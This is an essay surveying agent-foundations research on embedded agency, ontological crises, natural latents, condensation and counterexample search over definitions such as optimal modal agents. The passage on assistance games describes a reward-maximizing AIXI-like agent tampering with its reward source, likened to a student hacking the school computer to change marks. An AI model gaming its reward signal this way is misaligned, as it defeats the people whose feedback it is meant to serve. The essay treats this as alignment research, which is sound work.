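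Wyeth and Hutter leave several questions open. They don't know whether normalization also works in environments with chance, and suspect that it doesn't. They also don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose the actions that confuse its predictor. A third question is whether the original predictor "dominates" the joint one. One predictor dominates another if it gives every sequence at least some fixed positive fraction of the probability that the other gives it. Wyeth and Hutter have proved that the joint predictor doesn't dominate the original, and they conjecture that the original doesn't dominate the joint one either.

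#### Universes that contain the agent

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) combines self-prediction with oracles. The agent's hypotheses are "universes", programs that generate both its actions and its observations. To evaluate an action, the agent supposes that it takes the action, updates its beliefs about which universe it is in, and works out the expected reward.

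Suppose an agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself. If it cooperates, it is probably in a universe where its program cooperates, so the copy cooperates too. Mutual cooperation is better for the agent than mutual defection, so it cooperates. Because the agent is uncertain which program it is, it can reason this way without logical counterfactuals.

The agent's preference for simple universes supports this reasoning. Describing two unrelated agents might take a million bits each, but if the second is a copy of the first, describing it takes only a few more bits. Meulemans and colleagues prove that this preference connects an agent's beliefs about itself with its beliefs about its environment, whichever universal computer measures simplicity. The preference also makes some universes with similar agents much more probable than they would be if the agent treated itself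 and its environment as independent.

They then prove that groups of these agents converge to a "subjective" equilibrium, provided the agents plan increasingly far ahead and calculate increasingly accurately. Convergence can fail if the agents always plan the same number of steps ahead. The proof of that failure also disproved a 2023 conjecture about Self-AIXI, an earlier self-predicting agent that plans one step ahead.

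The word "subjective" makes the convergence theorem much weaker, because it means that each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs, including beliefs about actions it never tries. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic policy and environment, some beliefs make that policy the agent's best response. For example, if an agent believes that any change in its behaviour would be a sign that it lives in a terrible universe, it will never change its behaviour and never find out that it was wrong. The agent that always takes $5 instead of $10 fails to correct its mistake for a similar reason. So the model replaces the problem of defining counterfactuals with the problem of choosing initial beliefs, which is easier to state but may not be easier to solve.

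The agents also have to share the same oracle, which ensures that their predictions about each other are consistent. Real agents have no such oracle. Meulemans and colleagues list this as a problem for future work, along with how an agent could safely change its own decision procedure or goals.

### Choosing where the agent ends

In these models, something still marks certain events as the agent's actions. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, treat the boundary as something that people can move. A Cartesian frame consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of options for the environment, and a function that assigns a possible world to each pair of options. A frame can be written as a table, like this one of a driver's routes, with numbers for how much she likes each outcome:

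| Route | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seaside | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Country road | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If the driver commits to avoiding the country road, the frame loses a row, and the driver with fewer options is an "additive subagent" of the original driver. If instead one person chooses the route and another chooses the speed, each is a "multiplicative subagent" of the pair. For the person choosing the route, the other's choice of speed is part of the environment, like the weather.

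Garrabrant and colleagues prove that two operations are enough to produce every subagent in their theory. The first removes some of the larger agent's options, and the second then divides control over the rest. For example, a company might commit to a budget and then let its sales department set prices within it.

The frames have no probabilities yet and only the beginnings of a theory of utility. In them, an agent can also freely choose any row of its table, so they can't express the five-and-ten problem, which arises when an agent reasons about which row its own code selects.

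Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism, from 2021, removes the special input and output channels. Roughly, its hypotheses describe the physical world and which programs that world is running, and the agent has to find itself among those programs. Wyeth and Hutter leave it out of their analysis because they consider it a more extreme departure from AIXI. Like most of the other candidates, infra-Bayesian physicalism mainly addresses decision theory and world-models.

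### How much the models cover

| Model | Decision theory | World-models | Robust delegation | Subsystem alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent as bits in the world's memory | Scores the result | Scores the result | Scores the result | Scores the result |
| Reflective oracles | Best responses to other players | World can contain equally powerful agents | Not covered | Not covered |
| Joint AIXI | Actions count as evidence | Can fail to learn a simple world | Not covered | Not covered |
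| Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence | Actions count as evidence about similar agents | World contains the agent | Left open | Not covered |
| Cartesian frames | Lists options without choosing | Moves between levels of detail | Covers commitments, not trust | Defines subagents, but not their goals |

Decision theory and world-models increasingly look like one formal problem, because researchers made progress on both by letting an agent's hypotheses include the agent itself. This work mostly leaves out the other two strands, robust delegation and subsystem alignment, probably because its agents can compute without limit. Such an agent gains nothing from a faster successor and does not need to hand part of its thinking to a subsystem. Wyeth and Hutter, who otherwise admire AIXI with a reflective oracle, call its unlimited computing power a serious limitation and say it is unclear how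 such an agent would treat its own improvement.

Research on trusting successors also developed separately, using provability and expected utility instead of universal prediction. A theory of agents with limited computing power might unite it with the rest of embedded agency, but nobody has found one that the field accepts.

### Three views of the problem

Giving up on a single correct boundary between an agent and its environment removes some questions about what an agent really is, but practical problems remain. Some people think embedded agency is a cluster of confusions, because physics doesn't mark this boundary. People draw it for their own purposes, so questions that assume a true boundary should disappear once everyone recognizes this. Cartesian frames suit this view, because many different frames can describe the same world. But a robot's designers still have to choose a frame, and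 the robot may still damage its own circuits or build an untrustworthy successor.

Cole Wyeth argues for making the problems rigorous within the theory of AIXI. In the introduction to his series *AIXI Agent foundations*, he says that people have mostly stated AIXI's limitations informally, and that he expects many of them to be repairable or not to arise in practice. The work on joint AIXI, for example, turned a vague complaint that AIXI can't model itself into a theorem about a particular failure, a partial repair and a conjecture, all of which a prover can use. The method works less well for problems that come from limited computing power, which AIXI's definition leaves out.

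A third possibility is that embedded agency will split into separate fields. Wyeth has some sympathy for this too. In *We are confused about agency*, from February 2026, he compares agency to life. Living things share some principles, such as evolution and thermodynamic limits, but they work through many different mechanisms. He thinks agency is similar, and is about 65% confident that it is simply wrong to say people lack the concepts to discuss agency. He would rather name particular confusions, such as what it means for one system to reliably let another correct it.

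One commenter replied that the standard theory, in which agents maximize expected utility, has so many anomalies that there is probably a better one. The commenter added that physicists before Einstein could also have said they had plenty of useful equations about space and time, and they would have missed the point. Wyeth answered that expected utility works well for ideal agents, and that he sees no reason to expect an elegant theory of limited ones. Another commenter argued that a theory of limited agents should become the theory of ideal agents as the limits are relaxed. Wyeth agreed, but said this only describes what such a theory would be like if it existed.

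Another objection uses Wyeth's own comparison to a biologist in 1900, who knew about evolution but not about the networks through which genes regulate each other, and wouldn't have known that anything so important was missing. The comparison is a fair warning against being too sure that the main concepts are in place, but it doesn't show that the missing concepts would unite the four strands, since new ideas in biology have often created new fields.

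### Four open questions from AIXI Labs

When AIXI Labs announced itself in July 2026, it listed four examples of gaps in its understanding of how powerful learners come to resemble AIXI. None is a formal statement yet, but some are much closer to being one than others.

The question closest to a formal problem is how ideal predictors turn the universal distribution, the weighted mixture of programs that AIXI-like agents use, into probabilities that add up to 1. "Ideal" is undefined, but Wyeth and Hutter pose a precise special case as an open problem. They ask whether, for any computable stochastic environment and any infinite sequence of actions, joint AIXI's normalized predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. A prover could work on this now, and on their conjecture about which predictor dominates which.

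AIXI Labs also wants to know whether any limit-computable predictors are superior to Solomonoff induction, the method of prediction on which AIXI is based. The answer depends on what "superior" means. If it means that one predictor dominates the other and isn't dominated by it, the answer is easily shown to be yes. The binary digits of Gregory Chaitin's number Ω look random, and no program can compute them, but a program can approximate them in the limit. We can average Solomonoff's predictor with one that is certain the data will be those digits. The average gives every sequence at least half the probability that Solomonoff's predictor gives it, and does vastly better on Ω. Nobody at AIXI Labs is likely to care about this predictor, so the question needs a better definition of "superior" before a prover's answer would be useful. In August 2026, Wyeth posted an algorithm for a related problem,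 which mixes the computable probability distributions and can be stopped at any time.

How limits on computation and model size interact with the preference for simplicity is a question only partly ready for a prover. Someone could fix a time limit, give lower weight to slow programs, and ask which environments the resulting predictor learns. A prover could probably answer many such questions. But AIXI Labs wants to explain modern machine learning, which also requires specifying what program length corresponds to in a neural network and then testing that correspondence with experiments.

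The remaining question is how best to model embedded agents that reason about themselves as they improve, and it has no agreed statement. "Best" could mean most realistic or easiest to prove theorems about, and "improve" could mean getting faster, learning more or changing goals. This question is also the closest to the strands that the existing models leave out.

### Whether reinforcement learning is the right problem

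These questions all rest on the assumption that AIXI is worth studying. Wyeth provisionally takes what AIXI Labs calls a "modest stance", that AIXI is the simplest model rich enough to capture the problems of aligning a superintelligence. Textbook reinforcement learning usually assumes that an agent can recover from any mistake. AIXI's environments can contain traps that an agent can't recover from, and AIXI Labs thinks alignment depends on how an agent generalizes when it can't safely learn by falling into them.

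The commenter who objected that AIXI treats reward as the goal, not as a signal of what people want, finds it plausible that someone can define a sequence of learners that converges to AIXI. But the commenter sees little reason to think that the systems companies build are converging to it. Developers first train a model on a large body of data, then use reinforcement learning on short tasks with a fairly secure source of reward. People can judge performance on short tasks relatively easily, so the reward remains a useful signal. The commenter thinks developers will extend training to longer tasks only if they can keep the reward useful as a signal.

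On this view, the right formal problem is an "assistance game", in which the agent tries to do what a person wants but has to learn what that is from the person's behaviour and feedback. Such an agent is like a student who wants to write well and uses marks to find out how. Breaking into the school's computer to change the marks would only destroy information this student needs, though it would benefit a student who wanted high marks.

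A member of the AIXI Labs team says in the comments that they would, if anything, argue against training language models to be more like AIXI. The team studies AIXI partly to find out how such agents go wrong. That makes sense if powerful systems tend to become reward maximizers whatever their developers intend, but much less sense otherwise.

To study how one kind of agent might turn into the other, the commenter suggests constructing a sequence of agents that get better and better at assistance games until one ignores the person's signals, as AIXI would. With exact definitions of "better" and "ignores", a prover could try to construct the sequence or show that it is impossible. The commenter also wants the early agents to resemble today's systems, and checking that would take experiments.

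## Ontological crises: keeping a goal when the world-model changes

AIXI can replace its model of the world without losing its goal, because its goal is to maximize a number that arrives through its reward channel, and every model it considers has to predict that number. But people who build a machine usually want it to change something in the world, so they may prefer to state its goal in terms of rooms, people or temperatures. If the machine later adopts a model without these things, it has an ontological crisis.

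Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) describes an agent that knows only classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. In classical physics, temperature depends on how atoms move, so the goal is clear. Then the agent switches to a quantum-mechanical model, in which atoms aren't clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. The agent now predicts the world better, but it can no longer tell which of the predicted states have the right temperature.

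LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* gives a similar example in people: a believer who loses faith in God finds that some old goals no longer make sense and has to rebuild them to fit the new view. De Blanc suggests studying how people do this, since an agent that serves human values may need to reinterpret them as people would. He rejects AIXI's solution, a reward signal, because the signal is only a proxy for what the designers care about, and the agent may try to manipulate whatever produces it.

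### De Blanc's procedure

De Blanc considers models with finitely many hidden states. At each step the agent takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and the agent gets a sensor reading that depends on that state. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probability of each transition between states. Another matrix, A, gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The old model is O₀, the new one is O₁, and the agent's utility function U assigns a number to each state of O₀.

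To carry the utility function U over to the new model, de Blanc looks for a map φ from new states to old ones. The map can be probabilistic. If φ sends a new state to an old state worth 1 with probability 0.7, and to one worth 0 with probability 0.3, then the new state is worth 0.7.

He wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models have the same structure, φ should match them state for state, and if they nearly do, it should come close. He therefore adds a second map, ψ, from old states to new ones, and chooses the pair that minimizes

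Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over all states. It measures how poorly the predictions on the right match those on the left. If something is certain to happen and a prediction gives it probability p, the divergence is −log₂ p bits, which is 0 when p is 1 and 1 when p is 50%. The first term translates a state of the new model into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there, translates the result back, and compares it with the new model's own prediction. The second term does the same in reverse, and the last two compare sensor readings.

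De Blanc explains the sensor terms correctly in words, but a proof assistant would have rejected his printed formula for them because it multiplies matrices whose sizes don't match.

He tried the procedure on an agent that wants to stand at the right end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four squares, then learns it has five. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. A search program started from random maps and improved them until no small change helped. Its runs ended at several different maps. The best of ten runs matched the ends with the ends and split the middle square about evenly between two old ones. The right end therefore kept its value of 1 and every other square was worth 0, as most people would expect. De Blanc admits one could, at a stretch, argue for standing one step short of the end, since the corridor is longer than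 the agent thought.

### A building with two lamps

A smaller example shows how much the procedure leaves open. Suppose an agent has to keep the light on in a distant building. Its old model has two states, "off" (worth 0) and "on" (worth 1). The agent can press a switch, which changes the state, or wait, which doesn't. Its sensors give the same reading in both states.

The agent then learns that the building has two lamps, one in the kitchen and one on the porch, and that the switch flips both. The new model has four states, and there are at least two ways to translate the goal:

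| New state | Kitchen map | Worth | Porch map | Worth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both lamps off | off | 0 | off | 0 |
| Only kitchen lamp lit | on | 1 | off | 0 |
| Only porch lamp lit | off | 0 | on | 1 |
| Both lamps lit | on | 1 | on | 1 |

Suppose the agent uses the kitchen map to predict what a press does when only the kitchen lamp is lit. It translates this state as "on", and the old model predicts "off". Translated back, "off" could mean that both lamps are off or that only the porch lamp is lit, with 50% probability each. The correct result is that only the porch lamp is lit, so the prediction has an error of 1 bit. The error is the same for all four states and both actions, for a total of 8 bits. The remaining terms are 0, because the new model predicts the old one perfectly and the sensor readings never vary. The porch map also scores 8 bits, because the two lamps behave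 identically in the new model.

No map scores lower than 8. Two old states have to represent four new ones, so for each action the probabilities of the four correct answers can add up to at most 2, and the score is lowest when each probability is 50%.

The two maps disagree when only one lamp is lit. When only the kitchen lamp is lit, an agent using the kitchen map waits, while an agent using the porch map presses the switch. Two other maps, which count a lamp as "on" when it is off, also score 8 bits because the procedure ignores what the states are called.

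The best-scoring maps can also all be wrong. If the owner wants the light on to deter burglars, the porch map is probably right. But if she only wants passers-by to see a light somewhere, either lamp is enough, so the right map counts all three lit states as "on". That map scores about 13.7 bits at best, because in the old model a press turns "on" into "off", but when one lamp is lit, a press lights the other one instead.

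The owner's reason for wanting the light isn't in either model. A different scoring rule might give the third map a better score, but no rule based only on the models' structure can rank the kitchen above the porch, because swapping the lamps leaves the new model unchanged.

The procedure also assumes that the agent keeps the same actions and sensors, and it becomes impractical for large models. De Blanc calls it ad hoc and hopes it will inspire others to find something better.

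### When two models must share a concept

In *Natural Latents* (2025), John Wentworth and David Lorell study which concepts are certain to survive a change of model. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them differently. Each agent explains the observations with a latent variable, a quantity it doesn't observe directly. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that models can make identical predictions with completely different internal structures, so Alice can't assume Bob has anything like her concepts. Wentworth and Lorell ask when she can be sure that his latent variable determines hers.

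A latent variable Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: each observation alone determines Λ. In symbols, Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

For example, suppose two newspapers report the result of the same match and otherwise print unrelated crosswords. The result is a natural latent variable because a reader can learn it from either paper and, once they know it, reading one paper tells them nothing more about the other.

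Now suppose that Alice's latent variable Λ_A and Bob's latent variable Λ_B both satisfy mediation. The main theorem is:

Λ_A is a function of Λ_B, whichever Λ_B Bob uses, if and only if Λ_A is natural.

Both directions have short proofs. If Λ_A is natural, then X₁ and X₂ each contain all the information about it. Bob's variable has to account for everything the two observations share, so it determines Λ_A. Conversely, suppose Λ_A is a function of whatever latent variable Bob uses. Bob could use X₁ itself, because X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent given X₁, so Λ_A must be a function of X₁. By the same argument, it must be a function of X₂, so it satisfies redundancy.

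So if Alice and Bob both use natural latent variables for the same observations, each agent's variable determines the other's. They then have the same concept, even if they represent it differently.

Real observations rarely meet the conditions exactly. For example, a small sample of a gas gives a good but imperfect estimate of its temperature. Wentworth and Lorell therefore prove an approximate version. If each observation leaves at most ε bits of uncertainty about Λ_A, and Bob's variable satisfies mediation to within δ bits, then Bob's variable leaves at most δ + 2ε bits of uncertainty about Λ_A.

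They illustrate this with a coin of unknown bias. Someone tosses it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then tosses it another 1,000 times. Seeing the second batch leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first. By the theorem, someone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority side.

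Some pairs of observations have no natural latent variable, even approximately, and others have only an approximate one. Take the states of the kitchen and porch lamps as the two observations. If the lamps always match, "the light is on" is a natural latent variable, and every model that explains why they match has to contain it. If each lamp is lit half the time and they differ 1% of the time, knowing the state of one leaves about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the other. "The kitchen lamp is on" and "the porch lamp is on" are then both approximately natural, and the theorem correctly implies that they are nearly the same variable.

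Unfortunately, they differ in exactly the cases where the agent doesn't know what its goal requires. The error bound averages over what the agents expect to happen, so it is less reassuring when an agent can act to make a rare case common.

### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation is a close rival that covers whole systems of concepts instead of one variable at a time. Demski's *Condensation* (2025) explains it using the example of an information desk. Clerks answer visitors' questions from notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A visitor asks several questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The system is better when the clerk has to fetch less text, so shared information should go in its own notebook. For example, a notebook on differential equations avoids repeating the same material in the notebooks on fluids and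 on populations.

*Elementary condensation* (2026) works through a small case. One coin toss picks a topic, animals or tools, and three more tosses each pick one of two words on that topic. Storing each word separately takes 2 bits per word, so answering a question about the first two words requires reading 4 bits. But the two words contain only 3 bits of information between them, because they share a topic. Storing the topic once, tagged for all three words, avoids this duplication.

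A condensation is perfect if answering any set of questions requires reading no more information than the answers contain. Eisenstat proved that any two perfect condensations of the same data correspond. For any set of questions, the contents of the notebooks tagged with at least those questions in one condensation determine the contents of the notebooks tagged that way in the other.

Gillen and Chiang's *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* (2026) shows that the agreement between natural latent variables is a special case of this theorem, in which a single notebook contains everything the observations share. The general theorem is useful for goals because people care about things at many levels of detail, such as a city, a family and a particular chair.

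However, many kinds of data have no perfect condensation. In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat is still looking for a weaker condition that interesting data can meet but that is strict enough to make two systems agree. He offers a definition of "almost perfect" condensation, but says that he has defined the term differently elsewhere and that many of the choices in the definition are somewhat arbitrary. His cleanest theorem also requires concepts to be well separated in scale, which may not be true of a tree and its branches. Without that separation, each concept in one system may correspond to a small group of concepts in the other.

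Experiments haven't yet tested the main prediction. *Elementary condensation* computed the score for features extracted from the language model GPT-2 small and found that the score ranked the extraction methods fairly sensibly, but it didn't check whether two systems that score well contain the same concepts.

Demski's *Condensation and relevance* (2026) points out that condensation and natural latents both assume that the agents already share some variables, such as the readings of scientific instruments. De Blanc makes a similar assumption about actions and sensors. Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism instead defines goals in terms of which programs the world is running, but a designer then has to specify which programs matter.

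### What a prover can settle

By the checklist, theorems about maps and latent variables are ready for a prover, because their definitions are exact and a proof assistant can check their proofs. Natural latents also have good test cases, such as temperature and the bias of a coin. They have an adequacy argument as well, which is rare in agent foundations. The main theorem shows that, under its assumptions, the two conditions are exactly what guaranteed translation requires. Machine checking would be valuable, since the first proof of a related conjecture, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025), contained an invalid step.

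De Blanc wants his procedure to match two models state for state whenever they have the same structure, but it doesn't always do so. For example, suppose a model has two states that look alike, and every action leads to the first. When the procedure compares this model with a copy of itself, a map that sends both states to the first gets a perfect score of 0. If the first state was worth 0 and the second was worth 1, both are now worth 0, so the agent has lost its goal even though its model hasn't changed. A prover could also look for conditions that rule this out.

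Whether a map preserves what mattered is not yet a mathematical question, because making it one would require stating what mattered in terms that don't depend on the old model, which is the original problem. Two people could agree on every fact about the lamps and every theorem about the maps and still disagree about which map to use until they found out why the owner wanted the light.

### Whether a theory of concepts could settle the rest

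A good enough theory of concepts might turn this into mathematics after all. Wentworth and Lorell note that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have narrowed down what a word could mean, and that neural networks seem to contain many concepts that people recognize. If different minds tend to find the same natural latent variables, human goals may mostly be about those variables. Designers could then state a goal in terms of them, and the theorem would guarantee that any later model that explains the same observations can express that goal.

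This argument works well for de Blanc's first example. Wentworth and Lorell use temperature as a standard example of a natural latent variable, because separate parts of a gas all give nearly the same estimate of it and are otherwise almost independent. So an agent whose goal is about temperature could keep that goal when it gives up classical atoms. Similarly, people still wanted warm houses after physicists discovered quantum mechanics.

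One commenter on Demski's essay doubts that such theories will stay relevant. They expect nearly everything of value to eventually be abstract computation, and see no obvious reason why ideas from physics and engineering should apply to it. Another commenter replies that the same problems would then arise in simulated worlds, since those may resemble the physical one.

A more serious difficulty is that a theory of concepts can guarantee that an old concept survives without settling how to value distinctions that the old model lacked. The old goal specifies how to value both lamps being lit or both being off, but not only one being lit. The theory would also have to show that people's goals concern natural latent variables, which requires evidence about people.

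An agent could ask its owner about the remaining cases, but it would first have to notice that there was something to ask about. A prover could help by finding the best maps between two models and listing the states on which the maps disagree.

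## Counterexample search as a test of definitions

People can show that a definition is wrong without knowing the right one. Two researchers who disagree about what an agent is may still agree on a property that any good definition should imply. They can then search for an object that meets a proposed definition but lacks that property. This search suits AI provers because one counterexample is enough to refute the definition, and a machine can often check it.

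The procedure has four steps:

1. Write down a candidate definition and, separately, a property that everything meeting it should have.
2. Search for an object that meets the definition but lacks the property. Also check that something meets the definition at all.
3. If the definition fails either test, decide whether the fault is in the definition or in the expectation.
4. Repair whichever was at fault, then search again, keeping the old counterexamples as test cases.

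Provers can do much of step 2, but steps 3 and 4 depend on judgement. The philosopher Imre Lakatos closely studied how mathematicians handle those two steps.

### Lakatos on polyhedra

In *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, Lakatos (1963) follows an imaginary class discussing a conjecture about polyhedra, solids with flat faces. The conjecture is that V − E + F = 2, where V is the number of corners, E the number of edges and F the number of faces. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The teacher starts the proof by imagining that the surface is thin rubber. If one face is cut out, the rest will stretch flat on the blackboard, where the class can count its parts.

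The formula fails for a cube with a cube-shaped cavity inside, because 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Downing (2019), in *Concepts, Methods, & Heuristics in Proofs and Refutations*, lists five ways in which Lakatos's characters respond to counterexamples like this:

- Surrender: give up the conjecture.
- Monster-barring: insist that the hollow cube isn't really a polyhedron, and rewrite the definition to exclude it.
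- Exception-barring: keep the definition but limit the theorem, either by excluding solids with cavities or by retreating to a safe class, such as convex solids.
- Monster-adjustment: reinterpret the object so that it obeys the formula, for instance by counting it as two separate cubes.
- Lemma-incorporation: find the step of the proof that fails, and make it a condition of the theorem.

The hollow cube has an inner and an outer surface, so removing one face doesn't let the rest stretch into a single flat sheet. Lemma-incorporation therefore limits the theorem to solids whose surface does stretch flat after losing a face. This also excludes a picture frame, for which 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. A rule against cavities would not exclude the frame, which has a hole through it but no cavity. Restricting the theorem to convex solids excludes both, but it also unnecessarily excludes solids like an L-shaped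 block, for which the formula holds (12 − 18 + 8 = 2).

If a repaired definition gives the right answer in cases people weren't thinking of when they repaired it, that is a good sign that the repair taught them something. Adding an exclusion for each new counterexample may never produce such a definition, because a definition of "agent" with enough exclusions could fit every known example and fail on the next one.

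Giving up at the first counterexample is often a mistake too. Lakatos later argued that scientists regularly keep theories that a strict rule would count as refuted. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), he saw this as a reason to doubt the rule, because the rule made too much of the history of science look irrational.

### Looking for an optimal modal agent

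Modal agents choose a move in the Prisoner's Dilemma by checking what PA can prove about their opponent. One might call a modal agent optimal if, against every modal opponent, it gets the highest payoff that any modal agent gets against that opponent. Barasz and colleagues describe an opponent that causes trouble for this definition:

TrollBot(X) = C if PA ⊢ [X(DefectBot) = C]. Otherwise TrollBot(X) = D.

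TrollBot rewards agents for cooperating with a program that always defects. As before, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0.

An agent can get 4 points from TrollBot. Let ContraryBot be an agent that cooperates if PA proves that its opponent defects, and otherwise defects. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so ContraryBot cooperates with DefectBot. TrollBot finds a proof of this and cooperates with ContraryBot. If PA proves only truths, it can't prove that TrollBot defects, so ContraryBot defects and gets 4 points.

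| Agent | Payoff against DefectBot | Payoff against TrollBot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DefectBot | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 1 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 1 | 1 |
| CooperateBot | 0 | 3 |
| ContraryBot | 0 | 4 |
| Highest attainable | 1 | 4 |

An optimal agent would need both of the payoffs in the last row. To get 1 from DefectBot, it has to defect. But then a sound PA doesn't prove that it cooperates with DefectBot, so TrollBot defects and the agent gets at most 1 from TrollBot. No modal agent is optimal by this definition. (The evil problems that defeat every modal decision theory exploit a similar weakness.)

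#### Three repairs

The easiest repair is to exclude TrollBot. Barasz and colleagues say that nobody should expect a TrollBot to arise naturally, and wonder whether there is an elegant way to formalize that reasoning. Until someone finds one, excluding TrollBot is monster-barring, which means rejecting a counterexample to save the definition.

Another repair is to allow only opponents of rank 0, whose moves depend only on how the agent treats them. This excludes TrollBot but still allows DefectBot and a family of agents called WaitFairBot. Let PA+K be the theory obtained from PA by adding, K times, the axiom that the theory so far is consistent. WaitFairBot_K cooperates if PA+K is consistent and proves that its opponent cooperates. CooperateBot gets 3 points against WaitFairBot_K, the most any agent can get, because WaitFairBot_K cooperates only with agents that cooperate back.

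FairBot gets only 1 because it would need a proof in PA that WaitFairBot_K cooperates, and that would also prove that PA+K is consistent, which PA can't prove. An agent that looks for its proofs in PA+(K+1) achieves mutual cooperation, but it fails against a WaitFairBot with a larger K. Barasz and colleagues state that every modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails once K is large enough, so the restricted definition has no optimal agents either. They only sketch the proof because the full version took up too much of the paper, so the theorem is a good one to give to a prover.

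Since no agent meets the original definition, one could weaken it and call an agent undominated if no other modal agent does at least as well against every modal opponent and better against at least one. But CooperateBot, which any opponent can exploit, meets this weaker definition. For each modal agent V, there is a troll that cooperates with exactly those agents that provably cooperate with V, and CooperateBot gets 3 points from every such troll. A rival that does at least as well must also get every troll to cooperate, so it must provably cooperate with every modal agent. Modal agents respond only to behaviour, so they treat this rival exactly as they treat CooperateBot, and it never does better.

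Both definitions compare agents one opponent at a time, but when opponents can read an agent's code, how it treats one opponent can affect what it gets from another. One repair is to judge agents by their average payoff against a whole population. If a fraction t of the population are TrollBots and the rest are DefectBots, FairBot averages 1 point and ContraryBot averages 4t, so ContraryBot is better when more than a quarter are TrollBots. This repair is more informative, but someone has to choose the population, and that choice largely determines which agent wins. Barasz and colleagues left open whether there is a "natural, nonvacuous, and nontrivial definition of optimality".

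### Ways to search

The simplest way to search for counterexamples among modal agents is to list small ones and play them against each other. Suppose an agent's move can depend on whether PA proves each of four things about the opponent: that it cooperates with the agent, defects against the agent, cooperates with DefectBot, or defects against DefectBot. If PA is consistent, it can't prove that the opponent both cooperates and defects in the same contest, so nine combinations are possible. A tenth covers the case where PA is inconsistent and proves everything. The agent can assign either move to each combination, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such agents, including FairBot, TrollBot and ContraryBot. An ordinary computer can work out all 524,800 contests, including each agent's contest with itself, and find that none of the 1,024 is optimal. The short proof above covers all modal agents.

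Enumeration can find counterexamples only among the programs it covers. JustBot, another example from Barasz and colleagues, cooperates with any program that provably cooperates with FairBot. JustBot behaves exactly as FairBot does, so no modal agent can exploit it. But a program that recognizes FairBot's code, cooperates with it and defects against everything else scores 4 points against JustBot, which gets 0. Someone who searched only modal agents would wrongly conclude that JustBot can't be exploited.

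A finite model finder, such as William McCune's Mace4, takes axioms and a claim and searches for a small structure in which the axioms are true and the claim is false. Suppose a designer's only axiom about trust is that every agent trusts itself, and she expects it to follow that if A trusts B and B trusts C, then A trusts C. With three agents, there are nine yes-or-no facts about who trusts whom, so there are 2⁹ = 512 possible structures. The program soon finds one in which A trusts B and B trusts C, but A doesn't trust C. The designer can then add her claim as an axiom or decide that she doesn't want it to hold.

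Ten agents would give 2¹⁰⁰ structures, far too many to try one by one. Many model finders therefore translate the problem for a SAT solver, a program that searches for true-or-false values that satisfy a formula. The solver can rule out huge groups of combinations at once. Such model finders are good at checking whether axioms allow an unwanted outcome, as long as a small structure can show it.

Numerical optimization works better for claims about probability. The program starts with a random distribution over a few variables, measures how close it is to violating the claim, and keeps adjusting the probabilities to get closer. Language models can also propose constructions that no fixed list contains, including infinite families, as they have done for famous conjectures elsewhere in mathematics. A person or a proof assistant then has to check the proposal.

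### A refuted theorem about natural latents

A recent case in agent foundations involved both numerical search and language models. In Wentworth and Lorell's strict sense, a natural latent variable accounts for everything two observations share, and either observation determines it. A looser "stochastic" version requires only that someone who has seen either observation learns nothing more about the variable from the other.

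A commenter on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* gives the example of a mirror that fogs up and skin that gets goose pimples, depending on the temperature. If both change at about the same temperature, you can learn the same thing about the temperature from either one, but not its exact value. The temperature is then a stochastic natural latent. The corresponding deterministic one is roughly whether the temperature is in the range where the mirror fogs. Wentworth and Lorell wanted to prove that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one nearly as good also exists.

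Their proof relied on a theorem from *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025). Suppose that neither of two observations, X₁ and X₂, adds more than ε bits to what the other reveals about a latent variable Λ. A new variable, Λ′, is then drawn at random using only X₂, with the probabilities that X₂ gives for Λ. Once X₂ is known, X₁ adds nothing about Λ′. The theorem was that, once X₁ is known, X₂ adds at most 9ε bits about Λ′.

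#### Why it is false

The following game violates this bound. A player tosses two coins and wins if both land heads. Let X₁ be the first coin and X₂ an assistant's report of it. The assistant always reports heads correctly, but reports tails as heads with probability one in a million. Let Λ be whether the player wins.

Someone who saw the first coin learns nothing more about Λ from the report. Someone who has only the report would still learn a little from the coin because of the rare mistakes, but only about half a millionth of a bit on average, so ε is about 0.0000005.

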